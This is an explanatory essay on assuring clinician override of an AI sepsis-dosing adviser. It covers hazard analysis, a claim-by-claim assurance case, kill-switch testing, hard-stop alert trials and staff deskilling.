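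Hagiwara and colleagues built a prototype interface and tested whether different methods of explaining the AI agreed with each other, on the theory that disagreement could warn clinicians to look more closely. The evaluation used 40 images of skin lesions, and no clinicians took part. Two methods highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the model. On average, the area that both methods highlighted was only 13% of the total area that either one highlighted. Two other methods scored the importance of clinical concepts, and their average similarity was 0.70.

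The researchers treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. With an average overlap of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, nearly every image would fall below that line, so a warning based on overlap would appear almost every time and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. In the researchers' worked example, the system confidently predicts melanoma, and an agreement score of 0.363, nearly three times the average, prompts the clinician to review the case further.

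The researchers acknowledge that explanations can agree with each other and still reflect the same error, and that disagreement does not mean the diagnosis is wrong. Their analysis usefully lists ways a clinician could misjudge AI advice, but there is no evidence yet that the guidelines prevent any of them. They plan studies with clinicians. The analysis also ends at the clinician's final diagnosis, so it does not cover later failures, such as a cancelled order that still reaches a pump.

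### Making the advice safer

Festor and colleagues' 2022 study of the AI Clinician analysed the AI's advice but not the clinician's override. They considered how a patient could receive too little or too much of each treatment, as a HAZOP team would with the guide words "less" and "more". Clinical experts refined the results over several rounds into the four hazardous scenarios described earlier. Because doctors have not agreed on safe limits for sepsis dosing, the researchers had to choose thresholds, such as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg for untreated low blood pressure. They also repeated the comparison between clinicians and the AI at a range of blood pressure thresholds.

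Researchers retrained the model to avoid unsafe decisions by penalizing each one 30 points, a value they chose by trial and error. The retrained model made unsafe decisions at 1.9% of the data points, compared with 2.2% for clinicians. Retraining accounts for just under half of that difference.

The remaining 1.9% is about one unsafe recommendation in 52. If the invented adviser had the same rate and made hourly recommendations for ten patients, staff would have to catch four or five unsafe recommendations a day. Festor and colleagues used only past records, so no clinician could accept or reject the model's recommendations. Their figures help estimate how often staff would need to override the system, but they are no evidence that staff would do so or that the pump would respond.

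### What component-by-component methods miss

Many hospitals analyse hazards with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts start with individual parts or steps and work out what would happen if each one failed. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how radiotherapy teams use it. They map the workflow, list the ways each step could fail, and score each failure for how likely it is, how easy it is to detect and how severe it would be if undetected.

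FMEA can include people, since "nurse rejects wrong dose" can be a step on the map. But a team can easily fold the override into the detection score instead of analysing it as a separate step. For example, the team might list "recommends too much fluid" as a failure of the adviser and score it as easy to detect because a nurse would notice. The team would then be assuming that nurses catch the adviser's errors, which the hospital needs to show.

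*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* notes that STPA is unfamiliar, can take a lot of time and does not assess risk. A hospital with a long list of unsafe actions still has to decide which matter most, and FMEA's scores at least offer a way to rank them.

FMEA is weakest when every part works as designed and the combination is still unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they pressed harder and for longer. The best solution was to improve the software to give pilots the feedback they needed, but an engineer looking only at the pedals might have made them stronger instead.

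Something similar could happen with the sepsis adviser. Suppose a nurse cancels an order, sees no change on a slow screen and presses the button again. The second press restores the order, because the designers wanted staff to be able to undo a mistake, and the pump delivers the dose. An FMEA that checked the button, the order queue and the pump separately could easily find nothing wrong with any of them.

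## What does the argument look like, claim by claim?

The hazard table shows how an override can fail. An assurance case has to show why meeting the requirements would keep the patient safe, which a list of requirements alone does not do. Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which sets out each step so that a critic can dispute it.

### The notation

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, summarise how GSN works. Engineers write each claim as a goal and break it into smaller goals until they reach ones that evidence can support directly. They call this evidence a solution. The remaining elements explain the reasoning:

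- a strategy describes how the smaller goals support the larger one;
- a justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of strategy;
- context fixes the setting and the meaning of terms;
- an assumption is a statement that the argument takes as true without evidence.

According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a goal should contain only a claim, and a strategy usually begins with a phrase such as "argument by". A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support.

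A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. The basic symbols do not include one for defeaters. Some researchers use the term "assurance deficit" instead, which *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) defines as any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. A defeater is more useful to a tester because it describes something specific that might be wrong.

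### An assurance case for the sepsis adviser

The case below is an illustration. It uses indentation in place of the lines in a GSN diagram, so items under a claim either support it or limit its meaning. The solutions describe evidence a hospital would have to collect, and "D" marks the strongest defeater of each claim.

- G0 (goal): While this unit uses the adviser, a clinician can prevent or reverse any unsafe recommendation before it causes serious harm.
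  - C0.1 (context): The unit has ten beds. The adviser drafts orders and a clinician confirms each one.
  - C0.2 (context): "Unsafe" means that the dose matches an entry in the unit's hazard log, given the patient's actual condition.
  - C0.3 (context): "Serious harm" includes harm from the treatment that a patient receives, or goes without, after an override.
  - S0 (strategy): Argument by the conditions that an override needs in order to protect the patient.
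    - J0 (justification): If any condition is missing, an unsafe recommendation can still end in serious harm.
    - G1 (goal): The controls for rejecting, cancelling and halting exist, and they prevail over the software.
      - C1 (context): The adviser, order queue, network and pumps as installed on this unit.
      - Sn1 (solution): Results of testing every control on that equipment, including during network faults and restarts.
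      - A1 (assumption): A pump acts only on orders that are still in the queue.
      - D1 (defeater): A pump that loses its connection carries out the last order it stored.
    - G2 (goal): The clinician can recognise unsafe advice in time to prevent or reverse its effects.
      - C2 (context): The clinicians who work on the unit, with the information they normally have at the bedside.
      - Sn2 (solution): Results of simulated shifts in which some recommendations are wrong and staff do not know which.
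      - A2 (assumption): The clinician has information that the adviser lacks.
      - D2 (defeater): The clinician relies on the same faulty chart that misled the adviser.
    - G3 (goal): The clinician has the time and authority to act.
      - C3 (context): The lowest staffing level that the unit permits, and the expected rate of unsafe advice.
      - Sn3 (solution): Timings from observed night shifts, the policy on who may override or halt the adviser, and records of nurses doing both.
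      - A3 (assumption): Unsafe recommendations arrive one at a time.
      - D3 (defeater): A faulty data feed produces unsafe recommendations for every patient at once.
    - G4 (goal): Care is safe without the advice.
      - C4 (context): Care after one rejection and during a halt of the whole unit, compared with the unit's care before it introduced the adviser.
      - Sn4 (solution): Results of drills with the adviser suspended, and a review of what happened to patients after real overrides.
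      - A4 (assumption): Staff keep the skill of setting doses themselves.
      - D4 (defeater): Staff who joined after the adviser arrived have rarely set a dose without it.
    - G5 (goal): G1 to G4 stay true for as long as the unit uses the adviser.
      - C5 (context): Changes to the software, equipment, staff and patients.
      - Sn5 (solution): Repeat tests after each change, and monitoring results with limits at which the unit suspends the adviser.
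      - A5 (assumption): The monitoring would reveal that one of the other claims had become false.
      - D5 (defeater): Staff override less often, and nobody can tell whether the advice has improved or staff have stopped checking it.

### What "any unsafe recommendation" means

No hospital can test every recommendation the adviser might make, so the word "any" in the top claim depends on the definition of "unsafe" in C0.2. That definition is hard to write. A log based on Festor and colleagues' four hazardous scenarios would include giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. But they note that doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure this way in patients whose brain arteries have narrowed after a bleed. They also list hazards that their scenarios leave out, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure.

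A hazard log can therefore include some justified treatment and omit some dangerous treatment. The omissions matter more, because the top claim remains formally true even if the adviser harms a patient in a way that nobody logged. A reviewer should read the hazard log before the test results.

To meet "prevent or reverse" for fluid, the hospital has to show that staff can prevent the dose or stop it early, because they cannot take back fluid already given.

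### The assumptions and their defeaters

G1 is the claim that the controls prevail over the software when the clinician and the software give conflicting instructions. One defeater is that a disconnected pump may carry out its last stored order even after the clinician cancels it. Cancelling 300 orders while every pump is connected would not test this, but a hospital can test it by disconnecting pumps. If a pump carries out a cancelled order, the hospital can change the pump's settings or narrow the top claim to pumps that don't do this. It should still keep the defeater in the case, because a pump update could make it true again.

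To support the claim about recognising unsafe advice (G2), a hospital has to test clinicians with errors of different kinds and sizes, because a nurse who catches every tenfold error may miss most twofold ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

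The defeater for G2 is a shared source of error, such as fluid that nobody charted. Having a second doctor read the same chart adds little protection. The hospital's simulations should therefore include some patients whose charts are wrong, since simulations with only accurate charts would not test this defeater.

It is easier to document that clinicians have the authority to override the AI than that they have the time. Pan and colleagues propose that institutions set rules on who may act on an AI output, who must supervise and when someone must escalate the case or get a second review. For the sepsis adviser, the unit should also state who may refuse a recommendation and who may suspend the system. But a policy can't give a nurse more time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power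 to do so.

Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check and reject a recommendation. One unsafe recommendation is manageable, but if a faulty data feed affects all ten patients, checking and rejecting their recommendations would take twenty minutes. Halting the adviser would be quicker, so the evidence for G3 has to show that a nurse can halt it alone at night.

The claim that care is safe without the advice (G4) needs a standard of comparison. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians make hazardous choices too, so "safe" cannot mean free of hazardous choices. The unit's own care before it introduced the adviser seems a fair standard, but it becomes less informative as staff leave, because their replacements may never have worked without the adviser.

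Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring that could support the claim about later use (G5). Online monitoring checks the machine-learning component against its safety requirements while it runs. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that might make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In their example, clinical use of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. Monitoring only whether the software detected the cancer would have missed this.

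The patient can also change while the software stays the same. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a "trajectory safety case" for judging whether delegating a particular patient's care to an AI agent is still justified. Its claims include who supervises, how quickly they must respond and when the agent should lose authority. The sepsis adviser has much less autonomy, but the same idea applies to it. An override that is quick enough for a patient who has just arrived may be too slow for one who has already accumulated nine litres of fluid and so has less room for error.

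### Why one false claim defeats the top claim

In this example, an AI adviser recommends extra fluid at three in the morning for a patient who already has too much. Each version of the example makes one of the five claims false and keeps the other four true.

- If the controls do not prevail (G1), the nurse cancels the order and the pump delivers the fluid anyway.
- If the nurse cannot recognise the error (G2), she confirms the order and has no reason to cancel it later.
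- If she lacks time (G3), she confirms the order in a hurry, notices the patient's swollen legs, and has to answer another patient's alarm before she can cancel it.
- If care is unsafe without the advice (G4), she rejects the fluid, but nobody works out what to do about the patient's low blood pressure.
- If the claims do not stay true (G5), the override worked in the tests in March, but a software update in September has broken the cancel function.

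The last two cases defeat the top claim only because of how the hospital worded it. Without C0.3, the hospital could say that the recommendation did no harm because the nurse rejected it, even though the patient went untreated. Without the words "while this unit uses the adviser", the hospital could say that the claim was true when it signed the assurance case. Removing either would make the assurance case easier to support but much less useful.

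Jia uses a different structure in her published safety case for a vasopressor adviser. She argues that several barriers against a sudden dose change are diverse and effective. The clinician is one barrier and the infusion pump is another, so one can fail while another still protects the patient. The five claims above concern a single barrier, the clinician's override. All five must hold for the override to work, so strong evidence for one claim can't compensate for the failure of another.

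This also limits how confident a reviewer can be in the top claim. If a reviewer thinks each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90%. It is about 59% (0.9⁵) if the claims are independent, and closer to 90% if they tend to fail together, for instance because a staff shortage leaves nurses with less time to check advice, act on it and treat patients without it. These figures measure the reviewer's confidence in the argument, not how often an override would fail.

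### The weaker claim: "an override is provided"

A manufacturer might prefer the top claim "an override is provided", which it can support with only the first of the five claims. A lenient reviewer might accept even less, such as proof that the control exists but not that it still overrides the AI during a fault.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) proposes a test of roughly this kind for autonomous diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. It recommends that health institutions verify the override before buying a system, by asking whether a patient or clinician can stop the output from taking clinical effect without human review. If the answer is no, the deployment fails a basic standard of responsible practice, however accurate the system is. This is a sensible minimum, because a system with no way to intervene shouldn't reach a patient, and a buyer can usually check early whether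 there is one. But a buyer could answer yes for the sepsis adviser after watching a demonstration of the cancel button, before anyone knows whether the unit's nurses would recognise bad advice or have time to reject it.

The weaker claim is legitimate if everyone treats it as part of a larger argument. The manufacturer can show that its own controls work and state its assumptions about the hospital's pumps and network. The hospital can then build the rest of the case on that evidence. Problems begin when a hospital uses the manufacturer's case as if it supported the stronger claim.

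### What the published structures cover

Jia's case is the closest published example to the one above, though its argument about the clinician is thin. Her top goal is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is "controlled", since nobody can eliminate it. She leaves the argument about fluids undeveloped and works through one vasopressor hazard, a sudden change in dose. One supporting goal covers the clinician and training, but she describes evidence only for the goals about the model.

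Another of her goals is that the model is interpretable, which should help the doctor make an informed final decision. The evidence is a ranking of the patient features that most influence the model. Jia produced it by training simpler models to predict whether the adviser would recommend any vasopressor, whatever the dose. The ranking therefore gives a doctor little help in recognising the hazard in question, a dangerous jump in dose. Jia also says that her method and case study do not cover the system's use in practice.

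Picardi and colleagues developed an assurance-case pattern for clinical diagnosis. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hagiwara and colleagues describe this one as a way to justify using a diagnostic system by addressing the risk of misdiagnosis or harm. They consider it useful for showing that the AI function is safe, but say it does not fully address how clinicians interact with the output. By that description, it covers none of the five claims directly. Better diagnoses would leave clinicians fewer errors to catch but would not improve their ability to catch them.

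Picardi also helped develop AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson and colleagues describe in full. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and has its own argument pattern. In the deployment pattern, developers argue that differences between the planned and actual equipment do not compromise safety, that integration testing is sufficient, and that someone will manage any assumption that proves false during use.

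AMLAS therefore covers part of the claim about later use (G5), for the model and the platform it runs on, but none of the other four claims. Its monitoring can show that a model has drifted, but it isn't designed to detect that nurses have stopped checking the advice. When a model stops meeting its requirements, AMLAS relies on the wider system to recover, for example by switching to an alternative. In the illustration, that alternative would be the unit's staff, whose ability to treat sepsis unaided is the subject of G4.

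Hagiwara and colleagues rate AMLAS as "minimal" for how explicitly it models human–AI interaction. They credit AMLAS to a different team, whose survey was its starting point, and their description of AMLAS seems to fit that survey better. The rating is still fair, because Paterson and colleagues themselves say that developers need to combine AMLAS with guidance on the safety of the wider system. The sepsis study by Festor and colleagues shows the same gap in practice. They applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician but did not test deployment in the field, and they said the system still needed assessment by bedside practitioners.

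*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), by Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, comes closer to addressing the clinician's role. It proposes adding evidence about the model's reasoning to the safety documents that England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 standards already require. The framework has five checkpoints, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. Much of the evidence comes from techniques such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

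In Gigiu's simulated example, a sepsis warning system gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team recorded this as a hazard and retrained the model. Clinicians then reviewed examples of its reasoning on a dashboard. The framework supports part of the claim about recognising unsafe advice (G2), because clinicians may spot an error more easily if they can see which inputs led to it. It also covers part of G5, because it checks for changes in the model's explanations over time. It does not address whether the controls work, whether staff have time to use them, or whether care is safe without the advice.

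Even G2 has limited support. SHAP can rank only the inputs that the model received, so it would not reveal a litre of fluid that nobody charted. The dashboard review was meant partly to confirm clinicians' confidence in the model's reasoning, but G2 needs evidence that clinicians lose confidence when the advice is wrong. Gigiu treats explanations as corroborating evidence to use alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. The example does not describe a real deployment.

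The "autonomy safety case" proposed by Liu and Liu starts from the AI's authority to act and links it to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. A companion document, the automation scope of practice, records what the AI may do and under what conditions. They also propose controls for effective human review, and for withholding, downgrading or suspending the AI's actions when the supporting conditions fail.

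These proposals touch on four of the five claims. Suspending actions requires a working control, effective review requires a clinician who can recognise bad advice, the scope of practice deals with authority, and the downgrading rules apply after deployment. But the scope of practice mainly defines the AI's authority, so a hospital could document exactly what the AI may do without establishing that a nurse may halt it or has time to do so. Liu and Liu's stated aims also do not include showing that care remains safe once the hospital has suspended the AI.

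| Structure | Controls prevail (G1) | Clinician recognises unsafe advice (G2) | Time and authority (G3) | Care safe without advice (G4) | Stays true (G5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia's sepsis case | No | Partly: model's reasoning, and a training goal without described evidence | No | No | No |
| Picardi pattern | No | No | No | No | No |
| AMLAS | No | No | No | No | Partly: model and platform |
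| Gigiu's framework | No | Partly: explanations | No | No | Partly: changes in explanations |
| Autonomy safety case | Partly: suspending actions | Partly: human review | Partly: mainly the AI's authority | No | Partly: downgrading when conditions fail |

A hospital could use several of these structures within the five-claim case. Evidence from AMLAS could help it estimate how much unsafe advice to expect, which it needs for the context of G3. Gigiu's explanations could support G2 if the hospital also tests whether they help staff reject bad advice. The rules in an autonomy safety case could set the conditions for suspending the adviser under G5. For G4, the hospital would have to write its own argument, using records of its care before it introduced the adviser and drills with the adviser switched off.

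## Does the stop work, and is the patient safe afterwards?

Two claims in the sepsis adviser's assurance case do not depend on whether a nurse can tell good advice from bad: that the controls override the software (G1), and that care is safe without the advice (G4). A hospital can test G1 mostly on its own equipment. G4 is harder to test because it depends on what staff can do once the advice stops.

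### Testing the halt

People often call the control that halts the system a "kill switch". Pressing it in a demonstration shows very little, because the software is working, the network is up and the person pressing it knows where it is. A useful test changes those conditions. The tests described here are for the invented adviser.

Testers should ask a nurse on an ordinary night shift to suspend the adviser with her own login, and measure how long it takes until the adviser is off at every bed. The measured time will include any delay from finding the button in an administrator's menu or having to sign in again. Testers should repeat the test with an agency nurse, who may never have seen the button.

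The stop must also take priority over other commands. A nurse might suspend the adviser just as a doctor at another screen confirms one of its orders, or while the software is calculating the next hour's doses. Testers should recreate both situations many times with slightly different timing, because some faults appear only when two commands arrive almost together.

A stop should not depend on the component that it stops. If the adviser's own program runs the suspend button and freezes after sending a batch of orders, the button freezes too. Putting the block in the order queue is safer, because the queue can reject the adviser's orders even when the adviser is not responding. Testers can check this by deliberately freezing the adviser and then trying to stop it. They should also look for less obvious shared parts, such as a login server that both the adviser and the queue need. If that server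 fails, staff need a way to block remote orders at the pump.

The halt should also cover orders that the adviser has already produced. The hazard table dealt with confirmed orders waiting for a pump, but unsigned drafts are easier to overlook. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. When doctors placed an order from the alert's prechecked default, they signed it only about a third of the time. The researchers think that most of these doctors changed their minds before signing, but a draft may still be open on a screen when someone halts the system. On the invented unit, a nurse who returned to a draft after twenty minutes could confirm a dose based on the same faulty data that made her colleague press the button. The halt should therefore withdraw drafts as well as hold confirmed orders,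 and the test should include some of each.

Staff also need to see that the halt has worked. A blank panel could mean that the adviser is off, loading or recommending no change. The screen at each bed should show that the adviser is off and who is now setting the doses. This message should appear only after the order queue confirms the halt, because pressing the button does not prove that anything stopped. A simple test is to ask the incoming shift, who did not see the halt, whether the adviser is running.

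A hospital will have to repeat these tests. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases, new workflows and policy changes among the reasons that alerts in electronic records malfunction. The same changes could presumably break a stop that runs through the record system, so the unit should retest after an update to any connected system, not just to the adviser.

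### Designing the kill switch before launch

Bruce (September 2026) reported in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some US health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before launching the tool. Health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, explained why.

Hospitals also rely on clinicians to approve each order. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) quotes Richard Zane, the chief medical and innovation officer of a US health system, as saying that AI can "prebuild orders, but a clinician must click 'accept'". The invented adviser works the same way, but the unit still needs a way to halt it, because declining one order does not stop it from preparing the next.

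One reason to design the halt early is that staff and other software come to rely on a tool once it is running. Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore Health System in New York, said that health care organisations are "really good at addition" but "really bad at subtraction", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*. He was talking about the difficulty of coordinating several AI agents. On the invented unit, a second program might use the adviser's predictions to order vasopressor syringes from the pharmacy. If staff halted the adviser, that program could keep ordering syringes based on an old prediction.

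The hospital also has to decide when staff should use the switch. Becker's Hospital Review describes AI failures as gradual and not always obvious. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush, a health system in Chicago, wants front-line staff to watch for and report them. But a nurse with only a vague suspicion may be reluctant to shut down the adviser for the whole unit. A written rule would help. For example, it could let any nurse suspend the adviser without asking permission if two patients in the same hour received advice that contradicted their charts.

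### When a barrier is too hard to get past

A safety control can also stop something that the patient needs. The clearest evidence comes from alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians see so many alerts that they dismiss most of them, and *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which they ignored as many as 96%. Designers may therefore be tempted to make alerts harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine describes three options: a soft stop only issues a warning, a hard stop blocks the order, and a "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the clinician confirms, through a deliberately awkward procedure, that the patient needs the drugs.

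Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial, published in 2010. The alert blocked orders that would give a patient both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both makes bleeding more likely. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the alert by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

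The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new hard-stop alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The trial should have run for seven months from August 2006, but it ended a few weeks early because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the control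 group would be unethical.

It is unclear how much harm the delays did. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". Four patients were delayed for 194 alerts, or about one for every 49, but the numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. The delays are also hard to weigh against any bleeding the alert prevented, because the main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not what happened to patients.

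Another problem with that outcome is that the trial recorded a desirable response even when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed. The researchers discovered the delays because they were also monitoring patients for harm, as the ethics board had asked. A hospital testing its own barriers should also monitor patients for harm.

Later research is more favourable to hard stops but hasn't removed the concern. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed the evidence and found benefits but also unintended effects in 11 studies, including delays to care. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, covers 69 studies of alerts of all kinds. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported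 a benefit there. The review identifies the delays in Strom's trial as an exception. It also mentions an alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose.

In Strom's trial, the computer blocked the clinician, who then had trouble overriding it. The requirements for the sepsis adviser include similar barriers, such as blocking any dose above the unit's limit until a second clinician approves it. This is a hard stop as Powers and colleagues define it, since the user can proceed only if a third party overrides the block. The block is sensible for a tenfold typing error, but it could also delay a dose that a patient needs immediately. For example, a patient's blood pressure may be collapsing at night while the only other doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest. The unit could let one clinician give the dose in an emergency and have a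 second review it within minutes. Its tests should include simulated patients who need an unusual dose, and measure how long they wait for it.

### The patient still needs a dose

Engineers say a system is in a safe state when it no longer poses a danger, as is usually true of a robot arm once it has been halted. Suspending an AI adviser makes it safe only in the sense that it can't give any more bad advice, because someone still has to decide on the patient's next dose.

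The pumps also have to do something when staff halt the adviser:

- They could stop, but a patient who depends on a vasopressor may lose blood pressure within minutes.
- They could return to the last dose that a clinician chose without the adviser, but that dose may be many hours out of date.
- They could hold the current rate, but this may be the result of the bad advice that prompted the halt.

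Holding the current rate seems the least bad default for the invented unit, as long as a clinician reviews every patient soon afterwards. The clinician should start with any patient whose dose looks dangerous, then review those whose doses changed most recently on the adviser's recommendation.

Suppose each of these reviews takes six minutes, the time needed to work out one patient's fluid and vasopressor doses without the adviser. One clinician would need an hour to review ten patients, so the last patient would wait nearly an hour, and by then the first would be due for another review. The unit could call in a second clinician or review stable patients less often. Either could be reasonable, but the hospital should decide which to do before a halt occurs.

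Hospitals already have downtime procedures, plans for continuing care when a computer system is unavailable, often with paper charts and forms. A downtime plan for the adviser would need to specify who sets the doses, how often, and which treatment protocol they follow. It would also need to include where staff can find each patient's running fluid total if they normally read it from the adviser's screen.

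The plan should also cover the restart. If the adviser has no record of the doses patients received while it was off, its first recommendations will rely on an incomplete history. Staff should enter or check those doses before anyone switches it back on.

A general downtime plan may not fit very well when only the adviser is off. Everyone notices when the whole electronic record fails, but when the adviser alone is off, the charts and pumps still work and the unit looks normal, so staff might take longer to realise that nobody is working out the next dose.

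The best way to test the plan is to suspend the adviser for a real shift, with extra staff ready to help. The hospital can measure how long each patient waits for a review, how long their blood pressure stays outside its target range, and how many doses match an entry in the hazard log. It can compare the results with the unit's records from before the adviser was introduced. A drill on a quiet afternoon would do little to show that the unit can cope at night.

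The plan also depends on having enough people. Soha's *Bệnh viện Mỹ sa thải y tá theo dõi nhịp tim*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on Futurism, describes a hospital in Springfield, Ohio, that plans to cut dozens of technicians who monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely and use AI monitoring software instead. The hospital says this will bring vital information straight to the bedside, while critics worry about false alarms and network failures. If the report is right, switching off the software would not restore the old arrangement, because the technicians would no longer be there.

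### Can staff still do the work unaided?

Even a fully staffed unit may struggle if its clinicians have lost the skill of setting doses themselves. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Because of a randomised trial at the centres, doctors had the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used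 to it.

Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

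But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

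Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is also puzzling, because randomised trials suggest that this kind of software raises detection. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on, or perhaps something unrelated to AI had lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations with their study design, and they call for randomised crossover trials.

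A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The main measure was how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

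| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The results for the inexperienced group are less certain, because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

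A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in their unaided work. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

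Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seem less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. But the Polish study may be closer to a halt, because its doctors switched between working with and without AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegian doctors worked for a long time after the AI had gone for good. Three months seems a short time for the Polish doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, a clear reminder at the start of a halt might help a lot, whereas a real loss of skill would take practice to repair.

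These studies don't directly show how well a hospital's staff can treat sepsis. Looking for polyps is mainly a visual task, and a doctor who uses AI still carries out the whole examination. A clinician who confirms the adviser's dose may skip the work of choosing one, so that skill could fade faster. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI in the trial. The studies therefore provide little evidence about people who learn a task with AI from the start, as new staff on the invented unit would.

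*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The invented unit could set aside regular shifts in which clinicians enter their own dose before they see the adviser's. This would give them practice and give the hospital a record of their unaided decisions. The hospital could then compare staff who worked there before the adviser arrived with those who joined later. If the newer staff chose hazardous doses much more often, a successful drill with the most experienced clinicians would not show that a halt would be safe at night.

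## Do clinicians notice wrong advice and act on it?

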